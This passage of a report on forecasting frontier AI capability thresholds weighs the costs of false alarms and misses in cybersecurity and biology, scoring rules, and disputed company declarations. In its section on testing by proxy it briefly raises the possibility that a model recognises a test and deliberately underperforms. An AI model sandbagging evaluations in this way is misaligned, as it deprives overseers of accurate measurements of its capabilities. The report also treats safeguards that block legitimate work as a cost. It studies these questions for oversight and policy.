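A company takes the same steps in a false alarm as in a correct one, so the correct alarm over Astra also gives some idea of what a false alarm would cost. OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks, and on 1 September 2026 it was still holding back some smaller training runs. It gave no dollar figures for these delays. A company could estimate the cost of a delay by multiplying the monthly revenue it expects from a model by the months lost, then subtracting sales that are only postponed.

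False alarms also affect users. OpenAI warned that Astra's safety checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including long tasks and tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. ChatGPT users might be able to review a flagged action and continue, but a flagged task sent through OpenAI's API would stop. OpenAI expected the safeguards to interfere with users' work more at launch than it ultimately wanted.

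Some of the blocked work is defensive. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would also keep some agencies and businesses from fixing their own weaknesses while AI-driven attacks were increasing. A false alarm in cybersecurity can therefore cause some of the harm that the safeguards are meant to prevent.

A company that slows down may also lose ground to less careful rivals. In April 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 as High in cybersecurity and added safeguards. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) points out that Anthropic, which had its own new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had no cybersecurity threshold in its policy. Yet Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. Anterola and colleagues argue that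 weaker rules at one company pressure the others to match them.

Competition can also lower L, because holding back one model prevents less harm if criminals can use a rival's equally capable model. A higher C and a lower L both raise the action probability, so a company with careless rivals has a reason to wait for stronger evidence, even though the danger to the public is no smaller.

### Estimating the harm of a miss

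Researchers estimate the other side of the ratio with expected-harm models. For each kind of attack, they multiply three numbers:

harm per year = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

They do this once without the AI system and once with it, and the difference is the harm that the system adds.

The starting point for cybercrime is the damage it does now, which *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) estimates at about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Earlier estimates ranged from tens of billions of dollars a year to tens of trillions. The paper scales up a British survey of businesses and an American survey of individuals, then adds spending on security. Its estimate leaves out stolen intellectual property and damaged reputations.

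Anterola and colleagues divide the $500 billion among ten kinds of attack and estimate how much harm public access to a model like Mythos Preview would add. Three of the ten are:

| Kind of attack | Attempts per year | Chance of success | Harm per success | Current harm per year | Harm added by AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing login details by phishing | 80 million | 10% | $10,000 | $80 billion | $19.2 billion |
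| Ransomware against large companies | 50,000 | 50% | $4 million | $100 billion | $12 billion |
| Disrupting critical infrastructure | 60 | 10% | $3 billion | $18 billion | $0.01 billion |

The phishing estimate assumes that AI would add 20% more attempts, or 16 million, and that 12% of these would succeed. At $10,000 per successful attempt, that comes to $19.2 billion. The total for all ten kinds is $67.9 billion a year. It doubles if anyone can download the model's weights and falls to about $0.3 billion if only vetted customers have access.

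These figures are less exact than they look. Anterola and colleagues assumed the key values, which they call "author-calibrated priors", rather than measuring them. The baseline's confidence interval alone puts the total anywhere from $13.6 billion to $135.8 billion. For attacks on large companies, they use the 60% success rate from the simulated attack, but multiplying the chances of success at each stage gives only 8.4%, and they don't resolve the conflict. At the lower rate, these attacks would add about $2.5 billion a year instead of $18 billion.

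The $67.9 billion would also be the wrong number to use for L. For a weaker model that never completes the simulated attack, the same calculation still gives $49.9 billion, because it keeps the same assumptions about phishing and other common crimes. The more dangerous ability therefore adds about $18 billion. If these figures were taken literally, restricting the weaker model would also prevent tens of billions of dollars of harm, so a false alarm would be a benefit. Either companies should act well before a model can complete such an attack, or the assumptions about common crime are too pessimistic. The assumptions are at least partly to blame, because the calculation leaves out AI's help to defenders. If that help cancelled three-quarters of the added harm from common attacks, the $67.9 billion total would fall to $30.7 billion.

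Other expected-harm models consider a single danger. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) modeled malware that spreads by itself and destroys or locks up data, as NotPetya did in 2017 at a cost of about $10 billion. They estimated that if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to write the rare software exploits such worms need, the added damage from the first major worm would be roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year. This assumes that anyone could download the AI model and that it had no safeguards. They also surveyed 17 to 21 cybersecurity experts and superforecasters in each round. The groups broadly agreed on the size of the risk but disagreed about its parts, such as how willing governments would be to release a worm.

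Many of the inputs to such models are opinions, and some of those opinions are generated by language models. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) use both human experts and language models prompted to answer as experts. The prompt includes a warning that the model's past estimates have been overconfident. The same group applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), but a panel of human experts estimated AI's effect for only one of them.

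The costs are also hard to check afterward. A 20% rise in cybercrime caused by AI would add $100 billion a year in losses, but Lukosiute and colleagues conclude that the data are too incomplete to detect such increases directly. People could therefore still disagree about what a miss had cost.

### Biology

Anterola and colleagues decline to give a number for biological weapons. Sophisticated biological attacks have been so rare that researchers cannot use past records to estimate the number of attempts, the chance of success or the deaths per successful attack. They can only ask experts how a hypothetical attacker would fare at each stage, and they have no past attacks to check the answers against.

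Trials with real people have not filled the gap. In Anthropic's trials, Claude Opus 4 improved people's plans for a biological attack by a factor of 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by a factor of 1.97, just short of the factor of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance as a warning sign. Anthropic judged the next model, Opus 4.6, slightly less helpful. The trials were small and reported without confidence intervals, so Anterola and colleagues think both the rise and the fall could be noise. Even with a better plan, producing and spreading an agent would still be physically difficult.

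The median expert in a Forecasting Research Institute survey thought that AI as good as a team of virologists would add 1.2 percentage points to the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths, or roughly 1,200 expected deaths a year. To turn this into an action probability, a regulator would still have to value those deaths in money or express the harm from delay in lives.

### From costs to an action probability

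The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a needless delay costs $0.5 billion, perhaps because a company loses a month of sales. A missed crossing costs $20 billion, which could mean a one-in-ten chance of a $200 billion catastrophe. The action probability is then:

0.5/(0.5 + 20) ≈ 2.4%

One miss is as bad as 40 false alarms. Since either figure could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, the next table varies both:

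| | A miss costs $2 billion | A miss costs $20 billion | A miss costs $200 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A false alarm costs $0.05 billion | 2.4% | 0.25% | 0.025% |
| A false alarm costs $0.5 billion | 20% | 2.4% | 0.25% |
| A false alarm costs $5 billion | 71% | 20% | 2.4% |

The threshold for acting ranges from 0.025% to 71% across the table's nine cases, but a company can still use the table to make some decisions. With a forecast of 30%, it should act in eight of the nine cases, so it doesn't need better cost estimates unless it thinks the remaining case is likely. With a forecast of 1%, it should act in only three, so better estimates would be worth paying for. A scorer who considers the table's two extreme corners implausible could use 0.25% and 20% as the limits of a bounded Brier score.

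A company that can't decide between the figures should average the costs, not the action probabilities. If the three costs of a miss are equally likely, their average is $74 billion. If a false alarm costs $0.5 billion, the company should then act at a probability of 0.7%, well below the 2.4% that the middle figure gives. The possibility of a very large loss strongly affects the decision even if the best guess is moderate.

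The estimated cost of a miss also depends on the period over which harm is counted. Expected-harm models estimate damage per year, but a company may discover its mistake after a month and withdraw the model. Halstead and Righetti advise developers to count expected costs over roughly 6 to 12 months when they set capability thresholds. If the weights are public, the company cannot withdraw them, so it has a reason to count costs over a longer period and act at a lower probability.

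### Private and social costs

A company's action probability can be much higher than society's. Suppose the $0.5 billion and the $20 billion are the costs to society. The company bears the whole cost of the delay, but a catastrophe would cost it only $1 billion in lawsuits and lost customers. Its action probability is then 0.5/1.5, or 33%, compared with 2.4% for society. If the forecast is 10%, the company would profit from waiting even though the public would want it to act.

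A false alarm can cost society less or more than it costs the company. If $0.4 billion of the lost sales go to a rival, society loses only $0.1 billion and should act at a probability of 0.5%. If instead no sales go to a rival and the delay keeps defenders from doing work worth $1 billion, society loses $1.5 billion and should act at 7%. Both figures are far below the company's 33%, because the company and the public differ mainly in what a miss costs them.

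In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out that outsiders bear the risks of AI systems they can hardly examine. They want independent auditors to check companies' safety claims, and governments to require the leading AI companies they buy from to carry explicit insurance for AI risks. If insurers charged more for riskier models, a company would pay part of the cost of a miss in advance, which would move its action probability closer to society's. Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as the most legitimate people to decide how much risk is acceptable.

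### Cheap steps and costly ones

The action probability for each step a company can take follows from the step's cost and the harm it prevents. These figures are also invented:

| Step | Cost if no crossing comes | Further net harm prevented if one does | Action probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare stronger security | $0.01 billion | $5 billion | 0.2% |
| Limit access to vetted users | $0.2 billion | $10 billion | 2% |
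| Pause training for three months | $2 billion | $8 billion | 20% |

With a forecast of 5%, the company should prepare its security and limit access but continue training. The third column includes only the harm that the cheaper steps would not prevent. If the company attributed all $23 billion of prevented harm to the pause, it would pause at a forecast of 8%, even though it could get most of that benefit from steps that cost a tenth as much.

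American weather forecasters grade their alarms in a similar way. About 69% of tornado warnings are false alarms, according to *Reflecting on a Decade of Formalized Tornado Emergencies* (2025), but only 3% of tornado emergencies are. Forecasters issue an emergency only when they have confirmed a tornado and expect catastrophic damage. All three false emergencies in the study came from a single thunderstorm in Arkansas in April 2022. The higher standard also leads to more misses, and emergencies covered only 55% of tornadoes in the second-strongest class. Emergencies still work because people have usually had a chance to respond to the ordinary warning first. A company could likewise set a higher standard for a pause if it had already taken the less disruptive steps.

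### Alarms that come too late

The cost of a miss assumes that acting would have prevented the harm. Suppose safeguards take four months to build, and an unprotected model does $1.5 billion of harm a month. If work on the safeguards starts only when the model crosses the threshold, the harm reaches $6 billion before they are ready. An alarm four months before the crossing can prevent all of that harm, but an alarm one month before prevents only $1.5 billion of it, because the model is still unprotected for three months. A company that still controls the model can respond to short notice by holding it back until the safeguards are ready, but hospitals and other possible targets cannot.

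The usual calculation of net benefit gives both alarms equal value as correct alarms. A scorer could instead count the later one as a quarter of a correct alarm, because it prevents a quarter of the harm. At an action probability of 20%, one false alarm would then cancel the later alarm's value. A simpler method is to score the forecast that stood on the last day when preparation could have started and still finished in time, four months before the date in question. A forecaster who raised the probability to 90% in the final week would get no credit for the change.

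Even several months may be too short. Halstead and Righetti asked respondents about giving trusted defenders a dangerous model four months before its public release. The median respondent thought this would reduce the risk from worms, but several doubted four months was enough.

Tests by themselves may give no notice at all. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model a set of tests in which a system never passes a test for a level of danger it hasn't reached. If the true level is y, the threshold is y* and r(u) is how sensitive the tests are at level u, the chance of having detected the crossing is:

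P(detected) = 1 − exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral taken from y* to y

Suppose r is 0.5 at every level. The chance of detection is then zero when the system reaches the threshold, 39% when it is one unit past, 63% at two units and 86% at four. Under these assumptions, tests never give false alarms, but they always give alarms after the crossing. Advance notice has to come from a forecast or from an alert level set below the threshold.

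Bova and colleagues warn that competition between companies can lengthen the delay by leaving fewer resources for testing. They recommend dividing effort between tests for abilities close to current ones and tests for much more dangerous ones, so that a sudden jump cannot go unnoticed for long.

### Do false alarms make people ignore warnings?

A false alarm would do more harm if it made people ignore the next warning, the "cry wolf" effect. The best evidence on whether this happens comes from American tornado warnings, about three-quarters of which have been false alarms.

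Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different false-alarm ratios. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and expected injuries 14% to 32% higher, other things being equal. How early the warning came had about as large an effect. Simmons and Sutter had data on casualties but not on what people did after a warning, so they could only infer that people had ignored warnings.

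Surveys disagree about whether false alarms affect how residents respond to tornado warnings. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, interviewed people within a month of a tornado warning. The actual false-alarm ratio in a county helped to predict whether residents had taken protective action, but it did not predict how common they thought false alarms were. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed about 4,160 people in the south-eastern United States and found no link between the actual ratio and protective action. People who thought false alarms were more common were more likely to take shelter. But the ratio in respondents' counties averaged about 87%, and about 30% of respondents lived in counties where every warning had been false. Warnings were usually right in so few places that an effect would have been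 hard to detect.

Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015) found in *False Alarms and Missed Events* that both false alarms and misses reduced people's trust in the National Weather Service and their intention to respond to future warnings. A forecaster therefore cannot protect the service's reputation simply by warning less often.

The question has practical consequences because American forecasters did become more reluctant to warn. Between 2011 and 2015 the false-alarm ratio fell from 73% to 70%, while the share of tornadoes with a warning fell from 75% to 58%, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. If each correct warning covers one tornado, these rates imply the following for every 100 tornadoes:

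| | Correct alarms | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 75 | 203 |
| 2015 | 58 | 135 |

Forecasters gave up 17 correct alarms to avoid 68 false ones, a ratio of one to four. This was worthwhile only if a miss was less than four times as bad as a false alarm, which implies an action probability above 20%. That is hard to defend if the only harm counted from a false alarm is the time people waste in a shelter. Simmons, who saw merit in the change, also counted the later deaths that false alarms might cause. *Socio-meteorology* (2021), a study of flood warnings, similarly argues that only the cry wolf effect can justify the probabilities at which real warning systems issue alarms, though researchers still dispute whether the effect exists.

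An AI company could include this effect in its estimate of C. Suppose, in the invented example, that each false alarm made managers one percentage point less likely to act on the next correct alarm. That would add 1% of $20 billion, or $0.2 billion, to C and raise the action probability from 2.4% to 3.4%. The tornado studies don't show what percentage a company should use, because households decide within minutes and rarely learn why a warning was wrong, while managers can examine the evidence behind an alarm and ask what has changed since the last one.

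### Can anyone put a price on catastrophe?

Many people would object that the worst harms from AI have never happened, so no one can estimate their frequency from experience, and that a precise-looking result can hide guesses about every input. Koessler and colleagues share some of these worries. They warn that strict numerical limits would give companies a reason to produce low estimates of risk, and that setting the limits requires difficult moral choices about when benefits to some people justify dangers to others.

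If a catastrophe is treated as infinitely bad, L is infinite, the action probability is zero, and a company would have to impose its strictest measures on every model, however weak. A company that releases any model accepts some risk. Koessler and colleagues give the example of a release that raises the chance of someone acquiring a biological weapon by 0.01%. Other industries have explicit limits on acceptable risk. In Britain, nuclear regulators regard a yearly risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant as unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable.

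Rules that don't mention money or probability involve the same trade-off. Anterola and colleagues propose stronger safeguards for any model that completes the simulated network attack at least once in a fixed number of attempts, and they say this rule doesn't depend on their dollar estimates. Anyone who adopts it still accepts the cost of safeguards for harmless models that complete the attack and the harm from dangerous models that don't. Requiring two successes instead of one would reduce that cost and increase that harm.

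This reply does not make the estimates any better, and it does not show which ratio is right. Its practical value is that a company can work backwards from the rule it already follows:

L = C × (1 − p)/p

If a needless delay costs $0.5 billion, a company that waits for a 50% chance of a crossing before acting is treating a miss as a loss of $0.5 billion. Acting at 5% implies a loss of $9.5 billion, and acting at 1% implies $49.5 billion. Directors may agree that $0.5 billion is too low even if they can't agree on how much a catastrophe would cost.

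## When it is unclear whether a threshold was crossed

The Brier score, net benefit and related measures all compare a forecast with an outcome. The harbourmaster can read the outcome off a wind gauge, but no comparable instrument exists for dangerous AI capabilities, and a wrongly recorded outcome can affect a score as much as a poor forecast.

### Testing for harm by proxy

Many capability thresholds describe harm in the real world, but testers can measure only stand-ins for it. Anterola and colleagues divide a biological attack into six stages, from the first idea to avoiding detection. They found no test that covered every stage, had been validated by the wider research community and had not been saturated by the best models. Leading models score about 52% on the Virology Capabilities Test and human experts about 22%, but the test covers only practical laboratory knowledge. A model could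 therefore beat experts on such tests without anyone knowing how much more likely it had made an attack.

Companies also define similar dangers differently. Google bases its cybersecurity threshold on added expected harm, while OpenAI bases its thresholds on what a model can do. The same model could therefore cross OpenAI's High threshold but not Google's.

Tests of automated research have similar gaps. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. When Anthropic surveyed 18 people about an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, one thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher, according to the forum post *excerpts and notes on mythos model card*. A model may also recognize a test and do worse than it could. Anterola and colleagues suggest this as one possible reason Claude Opus 4.6 seemed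 slightly less helpful than its predecessor in Anthropic's weapons trials.

Even a good proxy needs a cut-off. In one biology exercise, graders estimated that the work participants did with Claude Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days to reproduce without it, compared with 8.4 days for Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its threshold for novel weapons. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the decision but asked what higher number would have changed it. Without a published cut-off, even someone who had predicted exactly 15 days could not have said whether that result would cross the threshold.

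### One threshold, several events

When a company "cannot rule out" that a model crossed a threshold, it has not established that a crossing occurred, so a forecasting question must specify whether such cases count. Anthropic applied stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Anterola and colleagues list this as a "precautionary" crossing of the threshold for known weapons. By September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 stated that the model had the ability described by that threshold. A forecast of January 2026 would be eight months too late if precautionary crossings count, and up to eight months too early if only confirmed ones do.

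In November 2026 a third kind of event appeared. Anthropic's threshold for automated research covers a doubling of the rate of AI progress that the company observes or expects. On 10 November, in a filing for its sale of shares, Anthropic announced that it had met this threshold because of what it expected from future models, as Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports. A day earlier, it had published its judgement that its newest model had not met the threshold. The two statements are compatible, but three reasonable questions about the same threshold had three different answers:

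| Question | Answer in mid-November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Has Anthropic determined that it has met the threshold? | Yes |
| Does Anthropic think that Claude Mythos 5.2 has met it? | No, though it called this uncertain |
| Has AI progress at Anthropic in fact doubled? | Unsettled |

Someone who gave a 40% chance to "a crossing by mid-November" gets a Brier score of 0.36 on the first question and 0.16 on the second. The third question has no score yet.

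### The company declares the result

The company that acts on a forecast usually also decides whether it came true. At OpenAI, an internal group of safety leaders reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, but the company's leadership makes the final decision, according to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). If declaring that a threshold was crossed would bring burdensome duties, the leadership has a reason to want more proof.

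When forecasts are scored against the company's declaration, forecasters who notice this will predict the declaration rather than the capability. Suppose a forecaster believes that a model has a 60% chance of reaching a threshold and that the company would declare a true crossing only half the time. If the company never declares a false crossing, the forecaster should give a 30% chance that it will declare one. A regulator who acts at 40% or above would wait if they mistook this for the chance of the capability, even though the forecaster's 60% estimate was high enough to act on.

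Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows how much can depend on a company's wording. In the public version, Anthropic put the acceleration from AI below the threshold, a factor of 2. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2 but said the true figure could plausibly be above 2, according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. METR, which read the private version, calculated that the report's own figures implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards "not crossed". A yes-or-no score would record this narrow and uncertain judgement as a 0.

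### Thresholds that move

A company can also rewrite a threshold while a question about it is still open. An AI Digest survey asked whether OpenAI would rate a model High for persuasion, the ability to change people's beliefs, by the end of 2025. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked categories, which left the question without an answer. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* predicted that the question about OpenAI's CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) rating would also end as "ambiguous", because OpenAI now tracked only biology and chemistry. That question later counted as a yes, so the median forecast received a penalty that an "ambiguous" result would have prevented.

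Anthropic's policy has changed even faster. Versions 3.2, 3.3 and 3.4 took effect between 29 April and 8 July 2026. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists changes to two thresholds since the previous report, those for automated research and novel weapons.

Dropping every question whose threshold changes is the simplest response, but it is fair only if the changes are unrelated to the outcomes. A company has most reason to revise a threshold when its models are getting close to it. Suppose 4 of 20 questions end in crossings, and the scorer drops two of those four because the company revised their thresholds. The base rate falls from 20% to 11%. If Forecasters A and B keep their usual hit rates and false-alarm rates, A's lead in net benefit at an action probability of 10% shrinks from 0.028 to 0.003.

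### Did Claude Mythos Preview cross the line?

Anterola and colleagues tried to replace company declarations with a calculation that anyone could repeat. They started from the companies' own thresholds for automated research. OpenAI's Critical threshold requires progress at five times the 2024 rate for several months, and Anthropic's requires double the normal rate, which they read as an average over a year. If "several months" means three, both bring the same extra progress:

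- Three months at five times the normal rate bring 15 months' worth of progress, 12 more than usual.
- Twelve months at double the rate bring 24 months' worth, also 12 more than usual.

They proposed a common minimum, under which a company crosses the line if its models improve at least five times as fast as the baseline for at least three months. They measured improvement with the Epoch Capabilities Index. The baseline was 16.4 points a year, based on the gain of 16 points in the 357 days between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

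Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, scored 161. Its rate of improvement depends on which earlier model it is compared with:

| Earlier model | Score | Days before Mythos Preview | Gain | Gain per year | Multiple of baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 145 | 134 | 16 | 43.6 | 2.66 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 152 | 61 | 9 | 53.9 | 3.29 |

Opus 4.6 was Mythos Preview's immediate predecessor, but it came out less than three months earlier, so the rule requires using Opus 4.5. The second multiple is almost a quarter higher than the first, but both are well below 5. To reach 5 over 134 days, Mythos Preview would have had to gain 30 points and score 175. So the "no" is fairly safe, even though Anterola and colleagues had to read the scores off a published chart.

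The answer is much less certain if the line is 2. A score of 157 would then have been enough, and Mythos Preview scored higher. Anthropic's own calculations gave multiples from 1.86 to 4.3, according to *Claude Mythos Preview*, an unofficial summary of the model's system card. Anthropic attributed the faster progress to human research and decided that the model had not crossed its threshold, which also requires that AI plausibly caused a substantial part of the acceleration. It held this view "with less confidence than for any prior model", in a passage quoted by the forum user andsoitis. Its main stated reason was its staff's everyday experience with the model, not a test result.

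The calculation also has weaknesses. Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's scores against the public index because Anthropic uses a different selection of tests. The index measures the speed of progress but not its cause. As Anterola and colleagues acknowledge, a company could also avoid crossing the threshold by releasing a model later. If the same model had come out 45 days later, the multiple would have fallen from 2.66 to just under 2.

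### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast can lead a company to prevent the event it predicted. How much this matters depends on what the company does and how the question is worded. Safeguards added before release reduce harm but leave the underlying capability in place, so they affect a question about harm but not one about capability. OpenAI's original framework dealt with this by rating models before safeguards, and the AI Digest's questions used those ratings. A delay changes the date of a crossing, so it can make a forecast that the threshold will be crossed by the end of the year wrong.

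Halting a training run can even reverse the ranking of two forecasters. At an action probability of 10%, A would have given correct alarms for all four crossings, while B gave one of them only a 2% chance. Suppose the company trusted A's forecast for that one and stopped training, so the model never crossed the threshold. The record now shows three crossings, and A's sound alarm counts as false:

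A: 3/20 − 6/20 × 1/9 = 0.117

A's score falls from 0.172 to 0.117, while B's stays at 0.144. B now leads because A's forecast prevented a crossing. A crossing that the company never declared would distort the scores in the same way.

Medical researchers face this problem whenever doctors act on a risk score. Suppose a score correctly estimates that 100 patients each have a 30% risk of a heart attack without treatment, and their doctors give them all a drug that cuts the risk by a third. About 20 have heart attacks instead of 30, so the score seems too high. Researchers first have to decide whether the score is meant to predict the risk under usual care or the risk without treatment. The most reliable way to check a prediction of risk without treatment is to compare it with outcomes in the control group of a randomized trial, whose members did not receive the drug.

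Without a trial, researchers can examine patients whom doctors did not treat. Simply leaving out the treated patients is misleading, because doctors tend to treat those at highest risk. A common correction gives extra weight to untreated patients who resemble treated ones. If doctors treated 80 of 100 similar patients, each of the other 20 counts five times. The method fails if doctors treated every patient of that kind, or if they relied on signs of risk that the researchers did not record.

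The correction is hard to apply to AI, because a company does not halt one copy of a training run and let another continue. A forecasting site can still copy the first step and define the prediction more carefully. It could ask whether a model will cross the threshold if training continues as planned, and cancel the question if the company stops. A would then lose no points for the halted run, but would also gain none for the most useful forecast in the set. We therefore learn little from conditional questions about how forecasters do when an alarm is strong enough to stop a project. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) want forecasting tournaments to reward preemption as well as prediction, since there is little to celebrate in predicting a disaster that someone could have prevented.

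### Four crossings are too few

Even if every outcome were recorded perfectly, 20 questions would be too few to tell whether A is better than B. One more missed crossing would lower a forecaster's net benefit by 1/20, or 0.05, which is more than A's lead of 0.028 at an action probability of 10%.

A scorer can use the standard error, which measures how much a result typically varies by chance, to estimate how many questions are needed. If B's one false alarm was also one of A's, their forecasts led to different actions on only five questions. A gained a full point on the crossing that B missed and lost a ninth of a point on each of four extra false alarms. The standard error of A's lead is then about 0.05, nearly twice the lead. For a lead of this size to be twice its standard error, a common minimum for taking a difference seriously, the set would need about 270 questions, with around 54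 crossings.

That figure holds only if the questions are independent, but crossings come in clusters. One new model can cross thresholds in biology, cybersecurity and research at once, and a forecaster who expected that model to be strong will be right about all of them. To allow for this, statisticians divide the number of questions by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of questions in each cluster and ρ is the correlation between results in the same cluster. With four questions about each model and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 2.5, so the 20 questions carry about as much information as 8 independent ones. The scorer therefore needs about 670 questions instead of 270.

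Forecasters' answers to most questions in the AI Digest survey were also positively correlated, so one surprising model could make the same optimists, or the same sceptics, look good across the questions. A scorer who estimates uncertainty by resampling the data should therefore draw whole models, with all their questions, instead of single questions.

### Writing the rules first

Scorers can prevent some disputes by settling the following before forecasting begins:

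- which version of a framework applies, and whether later changes to it count
- whether a precautionary or expected crossing counts as a crossing
- who decides, on what evidence and by what date
- what happens if the company halts training or drops the category

A clear rule can still score the wrong thing, such as what a company reports instead of what its model can do. A rule that keeps a threshold's old wording may cover the right capability but can be hard to apply, because a company that drops a category, as OpenAI did with persuasion, may stop running the tests that would show whether a model had crossed the old threshold.

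### Asking outsiders to judge

An outside assessor has less reason than the company to prefer one answer, but depends on the company for access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of the August report for METR. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. In November Anthropic did use its right to redact, and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about the speed of research, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that there were redactions, but readers could not check most of the evidence for those conclusions.

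Even with better access to evidence, it may be unclear whether a threshold was crossed. Much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's central estimate was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. A threshold of 2 times falls near the middle of that range, so the estimate does not settle whether it was crossed.

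An assessor in this position could give a probability that the crossing occurred, and the scorer could average the two possible scores. With q for the assessor's probability and p for the forecast:

expected Brier score = q(p − 1)² + (1 − q)p²

If the assessor thinks there is a 40% chance that a model crossed the threshold, a forecast of 30% gets an average score of 0.4 × 0.49 + 0.6 × 0.09 = 0.25. If the assessor had to decide yes or no, the forecast would score 0.49 for yes or 0.09 for no. The average is lowest (best) when the forecast equals the assessor's probability, so forecasters have a reason to predict the assessor's opinion, and any bias in that opinion affects their scores.

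### Scoring a measurement beside the event

A scorer can also ask people to predict a measured quantity, such as the multiple that Anterola and colleagues calculated. Suppose two people both thought it very unlikely that Mythos Preview would reach five times the baseline, but one predicted a multiple of 1.2 and the other 2.5. They would score almost the same on the yes-or-no question. Against the measured 2.66, their errors are 1.46 and 0.16. The second person is also closer if the scorer uses 3.29, so the disputed choice of comparison model doesn't affect the ranking.

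Measuring an index requires its own rules, because the tests behind it change as models master the old ones. Forecasters should know which version of the index will count. The index may also leave out the skill that makes a model dangerous, so it can supplement a question about whether a threshold was crossed but cannot replace that question.

### Scoring forecasters against one another

When the outcome won't be known for decades, or ever, forecasters can still predict one another's forecasts. Karger and colleagues call their version reciprocal scoring. The organizer randomly assigns forecasters with excellent records to separate teams, and each team predicts the median of the other team's forecasts. The teams learn within days how close they came.

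The aim is to make honest effort the best strategy. If each team expects the other to study the question carefully, it should do the same, because studying the evidence is the best way to predict the other team's answer. But forecasters could also score well without doing any work, by agreeing on a number in advance or by all giving the same obvious guess. Karger and colleagues say the method works only if the organizer makes these strategies impractical. They call the result a "silver standard", below the gold standard of real outcomes, and would trust it only where it proves useful, for instance by reducing random variation in the forecasts or helping to predict events that people can check.

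Errors that both teams share are harder to deal with. Suppose a forecaster believes that a crossing has a 40% chance but expects the other team's median to be 10%. If that expectation is right, the forecaster gets a perfect reciprocal score by predicting 10%. If the crossing then occurs, the Brier score is 0.81 for a forecast of 10% and 0.36 for a forecast of 40%, so the method would have rewarded the worse forecast. This is a danger for AI, where most groups of forecasters have recently underestimated progress.

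Karger and colleagues therefore propose that forecasters give their own probability, which the organizer scores when the outcome is known, and also predict the other team's median, which the organizer can score immediately. The two scores were highly correlated in short-run tests, though it is uncertain whether this holds over decades. Reciprocal scoring can also be used when a company halts a training run, since two teams can still predict each other's estimate of the chance that the model would have crossed the threshold. Their scores would measure how well they understood informed opinion about the model, but no one would learn whether that opinion was right.

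## The measures applied to forecasts that have come due

Some forecasts of AI capabilities have come due, so anyone can apply the measures to them. The AI Digest's survey for 2025 is especially useful because the same people forecast both test scores and OpenAI's risk ratings.

### Five test scores

The survey in *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and had 421 respondents. Most of them followed the AI Digest on X or read its newsletter. About three-quarters had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would lead to something as bad as human extinction. This group therefore seems more likely than most to overestimate AI.

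The group's forecast for each test is the median of the respondents' own medians, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. On RE-Bench, the code that a model starts with scores 0, and a strong human solution scores 1.

| Test | Best score given to respondents | Median forecast | Result at the end of 2025 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | −0.03 |
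| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | +7.1 points |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | −20 points |
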